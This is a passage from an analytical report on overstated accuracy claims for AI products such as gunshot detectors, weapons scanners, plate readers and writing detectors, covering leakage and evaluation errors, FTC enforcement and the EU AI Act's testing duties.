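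The assumption that alerts are correct can also harm people who were nowhere near a shooting. In Chicago, the inspector general's staff read 72 police stop reports that mentioned ShotSpotter but didn't match a specific alert. In ten, officers cited the frequency of alerts in the area as part of their reason for stopping or searching somebody. If fireworks caused many of those alerts, a neighbourhood could seem more dangerous to police than it was.

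### Evolv's weapons scanner

Evolv Express is a walk-through scanner that uses electromagnetic fields to estimate the size, shape and composition of metal objects. According to Army Times' *VA hospitals pay for AI weapons scanners testers say are error-prone* (2025), Evolv claimed that its AI compared these traits with the "signatures" of all weapons. The company advertised that the scanner would detect every weapon and ignore harmless belongings, so visitors wouldn't have to empty their pockets. It also promised to cut labour costs by 70% compared with metal detectors. More than 800 US schools had the scanners by the time the FTC sued Evolv in November 2024.

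The FTC alleged that Evolv's scanners missed weapons in schools while flagging laptops, binders and water bottles. In October 2022 a scanner failed to detect a seven-inch knife, which was then used to stab a student. School officials raised the sensitivity, which doubled the false alarm rate to 50%, according to Gizmodo's *Feds Say Evolv Is Over-Hyping AI Tech in Gun Detectors*.

Raising a scanner's sensitivity is like lowering the alarm threshold in other products. The scanner catches more knives but also flags more of the metal objects that pupils carry every day. The 50% is probably a share of the people scanned, though the FTC's announcement doesn't define it. If so, a school with 1,000 unarmed pupils would have to check about 500 of them each morning, up from 250. In 2023 Evolv introduced a more sensitive setting intended to find more knives. It warned that the scanners would still miss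 some knives, would raise more false alarms and might need more staff.

Evolv promised that its scanners would detect weapons and would not flag people who had none. Each promise may have been roughly true at some setting, but the FTC argued that customers couldn't get both at the same setting.

Evolv could show customers an outside test by a US research centre on sports venue security, which the company called "fully independent". But according to the *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024), the FTC alleged that Evolv had helped to design the test and to remove negative findings from the report. IPVM, a security equipment publication, obtained the full report, which shows that the scanner detected only 92% of very small pistols. The public version omits this result.

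New York City's police tested the scanners in the subway in the summer of 2024 and released the results in four sentences. ABC News' *AI-powered weapons scanners used in NYC subway found zero guns* reports that the police made 2,749 scans at 20 stations over 30 days. The scanners raised 118 false alarms and found 12 knives but no guns.

The police gave the false positive rate as 4.29%, the share of all scans that led to a false alarm. Roosevelt House, a public policy institute in New York, published a figure of 90% from the same counts, because 118 of the 130 alarms were false. Both calculations are correct. The police figure is more useful for predicting delays, since a million scans at that rate would produce about 43,000 false alarms. An officer deciding how much to trust an alarm needs the 90% figure. That figure may be too low, because the police wouldn't say whether the 12 knives were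 illegal or were pocket knives that riders are allowed to carry.

The pilot provides no evidence about how well the scanners detect guns. The riders scanned may not have had any, or the scanners may have missed some. Anyone with a gun could also have refused the scan, and the police didn't publish the number of refusals. To measure recall, the share of guns that the scanners detect, testers would have to carry guns through them.

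Evolv's November 2024 settlement with the FTC bars the company from misrepresenting how well its scanners detect weapons, how often they raise false alarms and the results of its tests. Evolv also had to let certain schools cancel contracts signed between April 2022 and June 2023, but it paid no money under the order. The company says the FTC challenged only its past marketing and not the "core efficacy" of its products, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Evolv announces resolution of FTC inquiry*. That description is generous to Evolv, because the FTC also alleged that the scanners missed guns and knives at average settings. No court tested the allegation because the case was settled.

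### The 71% misread rate for Flock cameras

Flock Safety sells cameras that photograph passing vehicles, read their number plates and check them against a "hotlist" of plates police are looking for. In 2026 Business Insider reported, based on police records, that the cameras had misread 71% of the plates in alerts sent to police in Roseville, California. Carscoops' *This California City's AI License Plate Cameras Were Wrong* (2026) repeated the figure and described the cameras in its headline as wrong "7 Out Of 10 Times".

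The 71% figure comes from the Roseville Police Department's own analysis of alerts from 2023 and 2024, and the department has published the counts on its website. Of 1,427 alerts about stolen vehicles or serious crimes, 1,011 were misreads and 416 were correct matches, a precision of 29%. The 71% is a share of alerts, not of all the plates the cameras read.

Most misreads never produce an alert, because the wrong plate number also has to be on the hotlist. The department hasn't published how many plates its cameras read. If they read 10 million over the two years, the 1,011 false alerts would amount to about one per 10,000 reads. Wanted cars are so rare that even at this low rate, most alerts could be false.

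Flock advertises that its software is more than 96% accurate. This is the share of individual characters that the software reads correctly, according to Red Banyan's *Did Flock misread license plates in 71% of police alerts?*, an analysis by a public relations firm that advises technology companies. Forrester's *Rules Of The Road* contrasts the 96% with the 71% as an example of a product that does worse in use than in the vendor's tests. Flock's software may have done worse in Roseville, but the two figures can't show this because they measure different things.

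If errors were spread evenly, software that got 96% of characters right would read about 75% of seven-character plates without a mistake. Flock has also claimed to capture 93 of every 100 plates accurately, according to the Institute for Justice (2026), which is suing cities over plate readers. Both claims could be true if the errors are concentrated on a few blurry plates. Red Banyan notes that Flock hasn't published the method behind its figures, so outsiders can't check them.

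Flock doesn't dispute Roseville's count but calls the installation unusual. The company told reporters that the city had asked for cameras that photograph only the rear of vehicles, mounted higher and farther away than Flock recommends, and that the hardware was old. This is a plausible reason for poor readings, and one city's result shouldn't be applied to every Flock camera. But the company has not published the share of correct alerts at a standard installation, which a police force would need for comparison. The problem in Roseville also lasted, and in April 2025 a supervisor told Flock that 16 of the 17 plates flagged in the previous week were wrong.

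According to the department, no misread in Roseville led to a stop or an arrest, because dispatchers and officers must check the plate themselves first. The department's count doesn't include wanted cars that the cameras failed to recognise. Supervisors complained in emails about missed reads, but nobody knows what share of the wanted cars that passed the cameras were among the 416 correct matches.

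A correct match can still lead police to the wrong person. *On Flock License Plate Tracking Cameras* (Schneier, 2026) quotes an account in which police were looking for the New Jersey plate 34 03 DTM but had entered 34 DTM, leaving out the small number in the middle. The cameras then flagged a car with the plate 34 10 DTM, and police arrested the writer who was driving it.

A Los Angeles police audit covering two months identified 161 people whom officers had wrongly investigated after plate readers flagged their cars, according to 404 Media's *LAPD Regularly Pulled Over Innocent People*. Red Banyan puts the total at 498 alerts, so about a third were false. The cameras had read those plates correctly, but the cars were no longer stolen or should never have been on the police lists. Roseville counts only misreads as errors, so it would have counted all 161 as correct matches. Some of Roseville's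 416 may have been the same kind of mistake.

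## Practices that produce overclaims

All of these markets have products whose claims go beyond the evidence, but the problem arises at different steps. A developer chooses what the product should detect, collects data and tests the product. A sales team then bases claims on the test results, and customers decide how far to rely on the output. The table sorts the main cases by the step at which the problem arose.

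| Step | Market | Case |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the target | Hiring | Emotions read from faces |
| Choosing the target | Hiring | "Fit" scores that mean different things for different customers |
| Collecting data | Medicine | Epic's first sepsis model, with antibiotics as a predictor |
| Collecting data | Advertising | Brokers' age and gender segments |
| Testing | Malware | Near-perfect scores on files already in circulation |
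| Testing | Gunshot detection | ShotSpotter's 97%, which counts unreported errors as correct alerts |
| Selling | Advertising | Active Listening, which used no voice data |
| Selling | Weapons scanners | Evolv's promise to detect every weapon |
| Selling | Number plates | Flock's 96%, a figure for single characters |
| Use | Face recognition | Matches that police treated as proof |

Some cases could go in more than one row. For example, the FTC alleged that Evolv also helped design the test it called independent. The step determines what would have fixed the problem. Honest advertising would not have removed antibiotics from Epic's predictors, and a larger dataset would not have made Active Listening's claims true.

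### How leakage inflates a score

Leakage is the best-studied data problem. Suppose a detector gets 70% of new cases right. Its developer tests it on 1,000 cases, but 200 of them were also in the training data, and the detector has memorised their answers. It gets all 200 of those right and 560 of the other 800, so it scores 76%. The general formula, with a for the true accuracy and s for the share of leaked cases, is:

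score = a + s × (1 − a)

If a fifth of the test cases have leaked, a product that is right half the time gains 10 percentage points on its accuracy score, while one that is right 95% of the time gains only 1. This kind of leakage therefore inflates the scores of weak products most, which makes those products harder to tell from good ones.

Most models memorise less completely than this. In *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal*, Sharma (2026) copied 20% of the test cases into the training data for eight datasets, which raised the AUROC by 1.5 percentage points on average. The gain was about 2.6 points for random forests, which can memorise individual cases, and 0.7 for logistic regression, a simpler statistical method. Language models may gain more. *Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse and colleagues, 2025) found that leaking a fifth of the test data into a language model's final training raised its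 F1 score by 0.08 to 0.11.

A developer can also inflate a score without copying any test cases, by trying several versions of a product and reporting the best result, which is partly due to luck. Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, measured this effect on 2,047 datasets, half of which had fewer than about 1,900 cases. Choosing between models by their test scores added 0.04 to the AUROC on average. Picking the best of ten versions that differed only in their random starting point added 0.045, but this effect disappeared in datasets of 5,000 cases. By contrast, using the whole dataset to put measurements on a common scale, a mistake textbooks often warn about, made almost no difference in either Roth's or Sharma's experiments.

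Both researchers introduced one error at a time into ordinary tables of data. Sharma warns that real projects can combine several errors, with much larger effects.

### What surveys of research papers show

Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, collected 22 reviews by researchers who had looked for errors in their own fields. The reviews covered 17 fields and found errors affecting 294 papers. By May 2024 their running list, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had grown to 41 reviews, 30 fields and 648 papers.

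Some of the papers had no separate test data. Others used the same patients for training and testing, or included a predictor that revealed the outcome. One model predicted high blood pressure partly from whether the patient took drugs for it, much as Epic's model used antibiotics. Kapoor and Narayanan also re-examined studies in which complex models seemed far better than older statistical methods at predicting civil wars. After they corrected the leakage, the complex models did not perform substantially better.

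These totals don't measure the share of research that has leakage. Some reviews discuss only a paper or two with known errors. In the others, the share of papers affected ranges widely, from 18 of 122 in a review of neuroimaging to 156 of 171 in one from law. Kapoor and Narayanan call their count a lower bound because most reviewers read the papers without checking the code.

Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020), in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, looked for a wider range of errors in 30 papers from the four leading security conferences. Their list has ten:

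- unrepresentative samples
- inaccurate labels
- data snooping, another name for leakage
- patterns unrelated to the real task
- settings tuned on the test data
- no proper comparison with simpler methods
- unsuitable performance measures
- neglect of the base rate
- tests only in the laboratory
- no realistic account of how an attacker might respond

Every paper had at least three of these errors. Unrepresentative samples at least partly affected 90% of the papers, and data snooping affected 73%. The papers discussed only 22% of the errors they contained. The counts involve some judgement. In a survey, 49 of the papers' authors agreed with 63% of the findings on average. Arp and colleagues selected the papers as representative examples rather than at random.

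Researchers often make one of these errors with Android malware detectors by collecting harmless apps mainly from Google's official store and malicious ones mainly from Chinese app stores. Arp and colleagues trained two published detectors on such a mixture, then on harmless and malicious apps that all came from Google's store. Recall, the share of malicious apps detected, fell from 96% to 85% for one detector and from 88% to 73% for the other. The address of Google's store was one of the five strongest signs of a harmless app in the mixed data, so the software had partly learned where apps came from. Accuracy for the better detector fell only from 99.4% to 98.0%, so a buyer who saw only that figure would hardly have noticed the problem.

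The problem has continued with newer methods. Evertz and colleagues, who include three members of Arp's team, examined all 72 papers about language models at leading security and software conferences in 2023 and 2024. They looked for nine errors and found at least one in every paper. The papers discussed only about 16% of the errors found in them. The two surveys used different lists of errors, so comparing them can't establish whether standards have improved.

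None of these surveys measured how common the errors are in commercial products. Kapoor and Narayanan exclude products from their count and point out that a company can try its software on a small scale before launch, which may expose an inflated score. Companies may also have more data than academic researchers. But vendors rarely publish enough about their tests for anyone to survey products in the same way. The surveys show that skilled researchers make these errors even when they expect other experts to read their methods, so a buyer has little reason to assume that a vendor's unpublished test is free of them.

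Babu, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Data Leakage in Automotive Perception*, interviewed ten engineers who develop camera and sensor software at a car maker. All had some idea of what leakage was, but machine-learning engineers saw it as a matter of how to divide the data, while designers and testers thought more about whether the data covered enough driving situations. They usually discovered leakage by noticing suspiciously good or odd results rather than by using a dedicated tool. Ten people at one company can't represent an industry, but modestly inflated scores could easily get past this kind of check.

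### Conceptual overfitting

In *Countering Privacy Nihilism*, Engelmann and Nissenbaum (2025) define conceptual overfitting as forcing a complex idea, such as depression or political belief, to fit data that represent it poorly or are irrelevant to it. Clean data don't solve this problem. They think developers do this mainly because it is convenient, and they trace the practice through three stages of development.

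Developers start with whatever data they already have. Engelmann and Nissenbaum compare them to the drunk who looks for his keys under a streetlight because the light is better there. To predict political views, for example, a developer might gather likes, friend counts and other profile data from social media users who state their party, then use the model to label users who don't. The developer doesn't have to explain first why those data should reveal a person's politics. People who state their party may differ from people who don't, so a model that predicts well for the first group may not do so for the second.

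Developers need a reference answer for each case they label, and they often choose one that is cheap to obtain. In one well-known study, researchers paid online workers to complete a standard depression questionnaire and used the results to classify them as depressed or healthy. They then trained a model to predict the classification from the colours in the workers' social media photos. Doctors use such questionnaires only alongside interviews, medical history and physical examinations, so the model learned to predict a proxy for a diagnosis.

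Engelmann and Nissenbaum contrast this with AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts protein structures. AlphaFold learned from structures that tens of thousands of biologists had contributed to a shared database since 1971, so its reference answers directly recorded what it was meant to predict.

At the evaluation stage, a developer may have only an accuracy figure and no way to interpret it. Engelmann and Nissenbaum ask whether software that predicts from a face whether someone is a Democrat or a Republican "works" if it is right 72% of the time. They admit they don't know how high a score should be. If half the people in the test belonged to each party, guessing would be right 50% of the time, so 72% would be evidence of a real pattern. The software would also mislabel 28 of every 100 people. Whether that is acceptable depends on how the software is used, which the accuracy figure doesn't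 take into account.

### Errors over two steps

Some products infer one thing and then use the result to infer another, a practice Engelmann and Nissenbaum call proxy hopping. Their example is a 2016 study that tried to detect emotions with a phone's accelerometer, which measures movement. The software used the sensor data to infer how a person was moving, then used the movement to infer the person's emotion.

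A simplified example has two styles of walking and two moods. The software identifies the style correctly 80% of the time, and the style matches the mood 70% of the time. If the errors are independent, both steps are right in 56% of cases (0.8 × 0.7). In another 6% (0.2 × 0.3), both steps are wrong but the errors cancel out, so the software still names the right mood. It is therefore right 62% of the time, which is closer to the 50% it would get by guessing than to the 80% a seller might quote for the first step.

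A developer can measure the combined error by testing the final output directly. But the test must compare that output with what people really felt, and the 2016 study relied on a questionnaire to measure their feelings. Any mismatch between the answers and the feelings would add another error, which the test could not detect.

### When two explanations fit the same data

Mukundan and colleagues give a mathematical reason why a good fit to the data can't confirm a claim about something hidden. Let o stand for everything the records contain about a person and z for a hidden trait, such as diligence. Any explanation of how the two go together has the form:

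p(o, z) = p(o) × q(z | o)

Here p(o) is how often a record occurs, and q(z | o) is the share of people with that record who have the trait, according to the explanation. For each record, the shares with and without the trait add up to 1, so adding the two groups together gives p(o) again, whatever values q has. Every possible q therefore fits the records equally well.

If 40 of 100 employees leave within a year, two different explanations can match the employer's records exactly. In the first, 30 of the 40 leavers lacked diligence, compared with 6 of the 60 who stayed. In the second, people left because of bad managers, and only 4 of the 40 leavers lacked diligence, the same 10% as among those who stayed. A leaver has a 75% chance of lacking diligence under the first explanation and a 10% chance under the second, and data on another million departures would not show which is right.

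Mukundan and colleagues find the same difficulty in epidemics. A thousand recorded infections could mean 2,000 real ones if doctors detect half of them, or 10,000 if they detect a tenth. New York's gunshot records are consistent with such a wide range of precision for the same reason.

The argument is sound, but it doesn't prove that diligence is impossible to measure. It applies to a particular set of records, and other kinds of evidence or well-supported assumptions could rule out one of the explanations. The uncertainty also doesn't matter if the same decision would be right under every explanation that fits the records.

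### Whether a useful prediction needs a theory

A seller could reply that customers want predictions, not explanations. Engelmann and Nissenbaum note that many American insurers use credit scores to set premiums. An insurer doesn't need to know why people with poor credit file more claims, because it can compare its forecasts with the claims customers later file. Mukundan and colleagues agree that an association can support useful forecasts in a particular setting even if nobody has established its cause.

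The reply weakens part of Engelmann and Nissenbaum's case. If photo colours did help to find people who score high on a depression questionnaire, a clinic could invite those people for an interview without knowing why the method worked. Engelmann and Nissenbaum object to software said to have the diagnostic value of a trained clinician, but the sentence they quote from the photo study suggests only that the results open "new avenues for early screening".

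When a seller claims to infer a trait that customers never observe, it needs a good reason to connect its records with that trait, because no later result will correct a mistake. An employer can find out whether an applicant rated "likely to leave within a year" did leave, but it can't check a diligence score in the same way. For identity or age, a tester can find out the true answer, so a good independent test can take the place of such a reason.

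Even a correct forecast can mislead a customer who doesn't know why it works. The Android detectors did well until the malicious apps came from the same store as the harmless ones. Users who knew what the software had learned could have predicted that failure. A correct forecast also doesn't show that acting on it will help. If employees leave because of bad managers, an employer that rejects every applicant with a low retention score may turn away good applicants and still lose the people it hires.

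### How AI products fail

For *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, Raji and colleagues started with a database of more than 800 AI incidents and controversies, compiled largely by journalists. They kept 283 cases from 2012 to 2021 in which a failure of the technology caused the reported harm, and used them to develop four categories.

| Type of failure | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible task | The available data can't reveal the target | Predicting crime from records that depend on where police patrol and what victims report |
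| Engineering failure | The design, the programming or the safeguards are poor | An Idaho formula for disability benefits, for which developers had to discard two thirds of the records |
| Failure after deployment | Conditions, attackers or users differ from what developers expected | Las Vegas police using unsuitable pictures in almost half of a year's face searches |
| Communication failure | The seller overstates or misdescribes what the product can do | ScaleFactor's accounting "AI", when human accountants did most of the work |

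Amazon's face recognition service, Rekognition, has also been classed as a communication failure. In 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union, a campaign group, used it to compare members of Congress with a database of mugshots and got 28 false matches. Amazon replied that police should set the confidence threshold at 95% or 99%. But the company had promoted the service with thresholds of 80% or 85%, and at least one police customer said it didn't know it needed to change the setting. The result is too old to describe current versions of Rekognition, but the episode shows how a seller can promote a product at one setting and defend its accuracy at another.

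The 283 cases can't be used to calculate a failure rate, because nobody knows how many products were in use or how many failures went unreported. The collection also over-represents failures that harm someone who can complain, such as a wrongful arrest, which makes the news. An advertiser who pays for the wrong audience may never notice the error.

### Why customers seldom ask for validation

Winecoff and Watkins (2022), in *Artificial Concepts of Artificial Intelligence*, interviewed 23 entrepreneurs at 20 young American AI companies, seven of them in healthcare. The entrepreneurs said that some investors and clients understood AI, but most either lacked the expertise to judge the evidence or weren't interested in it. When two of the entrepreneurs presented the science behind their products, investors dismissed it as a "science project" or a "high school project".

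Customers and investors wanted a high number. One entrepreneur said that people "just have artificial concepts of what's good and what's bad". A score had to be "90% or above", the entrepreneur said, and the company would switch from "top 3" to "top 5" accuracy to reach it. Top-5 accuracy gives the software credit if the right answer is among its five best guesses, so the switch can raise the score but not lower it, and the product doesn't improve.

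Comparing scores from different datasets can put a careful company at a disadvantage. One entrepreneur used varied data so that the product would work for more kinds of people. Its scores looked worse than those of competitors who had used more uniform data. A customer who compared only the percentages would have chosen the product with the easier test.

The same entrepreneur found customers more receptive to "the FDA stamp" than to statistics. That is understandable, since customers can check for a stamp without training, but FDA clearance doesn't always mean a product has been through a clinical test. A few companies emphasized scientific evidence instead. One listed its scientific references on its website to attract early customers who would read them.

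The interviews suggest why customers might not ask for validation, but Winecoff and Watkins did not measure how often customers ask. They interviewed sellers rather than buyers, and the entrepreneurs may have exaggerated both their own rigour and their customers' ignorance. Large customers such as hospitals and police forces may also have more expertise than a small start-up's clients, although Essex Police relied on test results that didn't apply to its software.

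### Critics who believe the advertising

Critics can also exaggerate what AI products do. Raji and colleagues use the historian Lee Vinsel's term "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts a seller's claims about a product and then warns how dangerous the product is. The political consultancy Cambridge Analytica became notorious for supposedly using personality profiles to manipulate voters, but according to an assessment that Raji and colleagues quote, its product was "barely better than chance" at giving individuals the right personality scores.

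Engelmann and Nissenbaum see a similar mistake among privacy scholars who think AI can infer "everything from everything". They argue that many of the most striking examples rest on conceptual overfitting. If AI could do this, laws that specially protect health or religious data would be pointless, because a company could work out the same facts from shopping records. Critics who repeat such overclaims may help the seller, because a warning that a product can read minds also advertises it.

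But stronger models have made some of these warnings more realistic. In 2022 Raji and colleagues called fears of losing control of highly intelligent AI "extremely premature", and thought worries about convincing machine-written misinformation relied on hyped accounts of language models. Those judgements are out of date because language models are now far more capable. The PRIVA-SEE prototype, which used models from 2024, could already infer some very personal facts from the contents of a phone. Engelmann and Nissenbaum concede that AI's growing power to make inferences is a serious problem for privacy law, even if AI can't infer everything.

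A stronger model may find patterns that a weaker one misses, but it can't determine which of two explanations is correct when both fit the same records. It also doesn't guarantee good results in use. Mukundan and colleagues cite an experiment in which 1,298 people worked through medical scenarios. Language models did well when researchers tested them alone, but people who consulted one identified the relevant conditions less accurately than people who used their usual sources.

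Large language models also make some testing errors harder to avoid. Evertz and colleagues point out that many developers no longer disclose what they trained a model on, so a vendor that builds a product on someone else's model often can't rule out that its test cases were in the training data. One model name can also cover several versions that behave differently. If the developer updates the model, the vendor may be advertising a test result for software it no longer sells, and its customers may not know about the change.

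## What the law requires sellers to prove

In the United States, most sellers can put an inference product on the market without testing it, because the law requires evidence only for their claims about it. The European Union's AI Act will require some products to be tested before sale, but not until December 2027 at the earliest.

### The reasonable-basis rule

US law prohibits deceptive advertising. Under a 1984 policy statement, the FTC expects an advertiser to have a "reasonable basis" for any objective claim before publishing it. The agency reasons that customers assume a seller has evidence for a factual claim. A seller without evidence therefore breaks the law even if the claim later proves true, although the FTC may not pursue such a case.

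If an advertisement cites a particular kind of evidence, for example by saying "tests prove", the seller must have that evidence. Otherwise, the amount of evidence required depends on the type of claim, the product, the harm a false claim would do, the benefit of a true one, the cost of getting the evidence and what experts in the field consider reasonable. By these standards, a claim that a scanner detects weapons should need much stronger evidence than a claim that an audience likes sport.

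The rule applies to claims rather than products, so a vendor that makes no factual claim has nothing to prove. *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement* (Sayyed, 2026) classes slogans such as "Like an expert in your pocket" as puffery, exaggeration that ordinary customers don't take seriously. A data broker's label such as "males 25 to 54" is harder to excuse because it is a factual description of the people in a segment. But the label doesn't state what share of those people fit the description, so the FTC would first have to establish what share buyers expect. Sayyed notes that when an implied claim isn't clear from the advertisement, the agency needs outside evidence of how customers understand it, such as a survey.

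Nobody checks a seller's evidence before the product goes on sale. The FTC asks individual companies for it, usually in private. It used to publicly demand evidence from whole industries, but stopped because this was expensive and added little to enforcement. A hospital or police force therefore can't look up whether a seller has a reasonable basis for its figures.

A few US laws regulate accuracy regardless of what a company advertises. The Fair Credit Reporting Act requires companies that compile reports on people for lenders, landlords or employers to follow reasonable procedures to make those reports as accurate as possible. According to the ACLU (2026), the FTC used this law against RealPage, whose automated tenant screening wrongly linked some applicants to criminal records, and announced a similar settlement with another screening company, RentGrow, in July 2026.

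### Workado's writing detector

Workado, formerly called Content at Scale AI, sold a program that estimated whether a person or an AI had written a text. The company claimed the program was over 98% accurate on text from ChatGPT, Claude and other AI programs. According to the FTC's complaint, as quoted in Truth in Advertising's *2025 Deceptive Ad Trends* (2025), Workado's website in October 2023 described the program as trained on "online blogs, wikipedia, essays, and more".

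The FTC alleged that Workado had not built or trained the underlying model. The model was trained on abstracts of academic papers and text from ChatGPT, according to Inside Global Tech's *AI Content Detection Company Settles FTC Allegations of Misrepresentations* (2025). Workado's customers mostly submitted marketing copy and other everyday writing, and the company had never tested the model on that kind of text, so its claim lacked external validity.

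The FTC cited independent testing that put the accuracy of Workado's AI detector on general-purpose text at 53%, and an official said the product "did no better than a coin toss". That comparison may be unfair. The FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025) describes the 53% as the share of non-academic AI-written text that the model classified correctly. If that description is right, the figure is recall, and the published summaries don't give a false positive rate. A coin toss would also flag half of all human writing, whereas a detector with 53% recall that flagged only 5% of human writing would be 74% accurate on an even mixture of human and AI text.

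The 98% claim fails on either reading. Even if the detector had never flagged a human writer, 53% recall would limit its accuracy to 76.5% on an equal mix of human and AI text.

The FTC announced the case in April 2025 and approved the final order that August. For 20 years, Workado may not make claims about how well its detection products work unless it has competent and reliable evidence when it makes them. It must keep that evidence, email eligible customers about the settlement and report to the FTC on its compliance. The proposed order also required it to describe the evidence on its website within a day of making a claim. The FTC's summary lists no fine or refund, but each future violation could cost Workado up to $53,088.

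The order doesn't specify how many texts, or what kinds, Workado would have to test. The law firm Crowell & Moring observed in *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims* (2025) that standards of evidence for AI performance claims were still developing. Even a careful seller can't be sure in advance that its test will satisfy the FTC.

Other writing detectors do much better than Workado's did. Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas compared three commercial detectors with an open-source one on several kinds of writing in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025). The commercial products were more accurate, and the best was Pangram, whose rates of missed AI text and false positives were both close to zero. Only Pangram could keep false positives to 0.5% without missing much more AI text. Language models have changed a lot since then, so a buyer in late 2026 would want a newer test.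 But the results suggest that a claim like Workado's could be true of a good detector, and that a seller could have checked it.

### Which AI orders still stand

The FTC has withdrawn at least one AI order. In 2024 it acted against Rytr, which sold a writing tool that could generate fake customer reviews. Andrew Ferguson, then a commissioner and now the FTC's chairman, dissented, as Zweifel-Keegan recounts in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*. Ferguson argued that the agency was stretching its powers by punishing a developer because other people might use its general-purpose tool to deceive. The FTC set the order aside in December 2025.

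The Rytr case concerned what customers might do with a product rather than a false claim about how well it worked. The FTC's cases about accuracy claims seem secure. In July 2026, commenters with very different views cited the Workado, IntelliVision and Evolv orders as proper uses of the FTC's authority. The commission had approved the Workado order unanimously under its current leadership.

### The proposed 2026 statement on AI accuracy

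On 1 July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement on the "suppression of accuracy" in AI systems. It concerns companies that deliberately steer an AI system's output towards undisclosed goals, particularly ideological ones, and has little to do with whether sellers have tested their products. Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026) explains that errors caused by technical limits generally raise less concern under the proposal. A sepsis model that misses most cases because its developers trained it badly would therefore not be a target.

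The FTC argues that AI companies have led consumers to expect the best answer their systems can give, so a company that secretly pursues another goal could deceive them. A company could avoid liability by disclosing the goal prominently. The FTC also suggests that Colorado's AI law, which aims to prevent discrimination by automated decision systems, pushes companies to alter their outputs. It suggests that federal law overrides such a law where the two conflict. In December 2025, President Trump had ordered the agency to address this issue.

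The proposal could affect hiring products in particular. Under the FTC's theory, a vendor that adjusts its applicant scores to reduce differences between men and women might have to disclose this prominently to employers. The ACLU replies that hiring discrimination is conduct that states may regulate, and that an unadjusted score isn't necessarily the accurate one. It cites a LinkedIn algorithm that favoured men because they looked for jobs more aggressively, not because they were better qualified.

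Three digital rights groups, Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026), asked the FTC in joint comments to withdraw the proposal. They argue that letting a government agency decide which AI outputs are accurate enough violates the constitutional right to free speech, and they compare the proposal to forcing a newspaper to print a disclaimer about its ideology. They also argue that the FTC has no power to override state laws in this way.

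The three groups' comments say that accuracy is easy to understand for software that classifies medical images with known answers, fuzzier for software that evaluates job applications, and "incoherent" for the overall behaviour of a language model. The products in this report are mostly of the first two kinds, so even a strong free-speech objection to policing chatbots would leave the FTC free to challenge a false recall figure. The groups call the FTC's earlier cases against such claims "meaningful consumer protection work".

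The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, shares some of the FTC's concerns. In *R Street Comment on FTC "Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy"* (2026), it warns that differing state rules raise costs and discourage small companies, and says more than 1,800 AI bills are pending in the United States. But it opposes what it calls "algorithmic speech-policing" by the federal government and wants Congress to set a national framework.

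Sayyed supports several parts of the proposal but finds its evidence thin. The FTC cites a figure that over 90% of the time, consumers accept AI answers without checking them. That may show that people rely on the answers, but it doesn't show what they believe about a developer's goals. The main evidence that companies secretly distort facts is a single news report about one employee's remarks. Sayyed suggests that the FTC should have a reasonable basis for its own policy, since it demands one from advertisers.

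According to the public record, the FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) was still a proposal with no effective date at the end of August, and the agency doesn't seem to have finalised it since. A final version would describe how the FTC intends to enforce existing law, but would not by itself create new legal duties.

### The EU's duties for high-risk systems

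The EU AI Act regulates products by use, and its strictest testing rules apply to uses it classes as high-risk. The developer of a high-risk system must test it before sale against measures and thresholds chosen in advance. Training and test data must be relevant and sufficiently representative of the people on whom customers will use the system. Article 10(2)(d), which Mukundan and colleagues highlight, also requires developers to examine their assumptions about what the data measure. A company that used billing codes to represent sepsis would have to address that choice in its documentation.

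Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, but the Act sets no minimum. Sellers must state the accuracy level and the metrics used to measure it in the instructions they give customers. Unless technical standards or regulators require more, a seller might declare only a metric such as AUROC, which doesn't show how many alerts are false. Because the instructions go to the customer, a job applicant or patient may never see them.

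These duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026. EU lawmakers agreed this year to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices.

Three of the six markets fall largely outside the high-risk rules.

| Market | Position under the EU's high-risk rules |
|---|---|
| Medical AI | Covered if the device needs outside certification |
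| Audience segments | Mostly outside, except for targeted job advertisements |
| Malware detection | Mostly outside |
| Face recognition | Searches of a watchlist or database covered; checks of a single claimed identity outside |
| Personality and emotion scores in hiring | Covered, apart from the emotion inferences that the Act already bans |
| Gunshot detectors, weapons scanners and number plate readers | Mostly outside |

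The Act's list of high-risk police uses mostly covers systems that assess people or evidence, such as software that predicts reoffending. Gunshot detectors and plate readers report a sound or a number plate, so they don't clearly fit the list, though a particular product might if police used its output to profile somebody. This is the most important gap, because an error can lead armed police to the wrong person.

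### Medical approval and voluntary guidance

Medical regulation is the only one of these systems in which an outside body already examines products before sale. Even there, US clearance often requires no prospective study in patients. Under the AI Act, sellers of hiring software will assess their own compliance, so the Act's written requirements could be stricter than those of medical regulation but weaker in practice.

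NIST's guidance is closer to what researchers would want. It recommends that developers demonstrate validity before deployment, document their assumptions, consult experts in the field and respond when customers use a product outside the conditions in which it was tested. But the guidance is voluntary, so a company faces no penalty for ignoring it unless a contract or law requires compliance.

| System | What a seller must show | Who checks |
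|---|---|---|
| US advertising law | Evidence for factual claims, before making them | FTC, after the claim appears |
| US medical device law | Similarity to an existing device, or safety and effectiveness | FDA, before sale |
| EU high-risk rules | Suitable data, test results and a declared accuracy | Usually the seller for hiring products; often an outside body for medical ones |
| NIST guidance | Nothing, but it recommends proof of validity | Nobody |

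### Two proposals to make companies justify inferences

Data protection law gives people some control over their records but much less over what companies conclude from them. An applicant can correct a wrong employment date, but if the dates are right and an employer reads them as a sign of laziness, there may be nothing in the record to correct.

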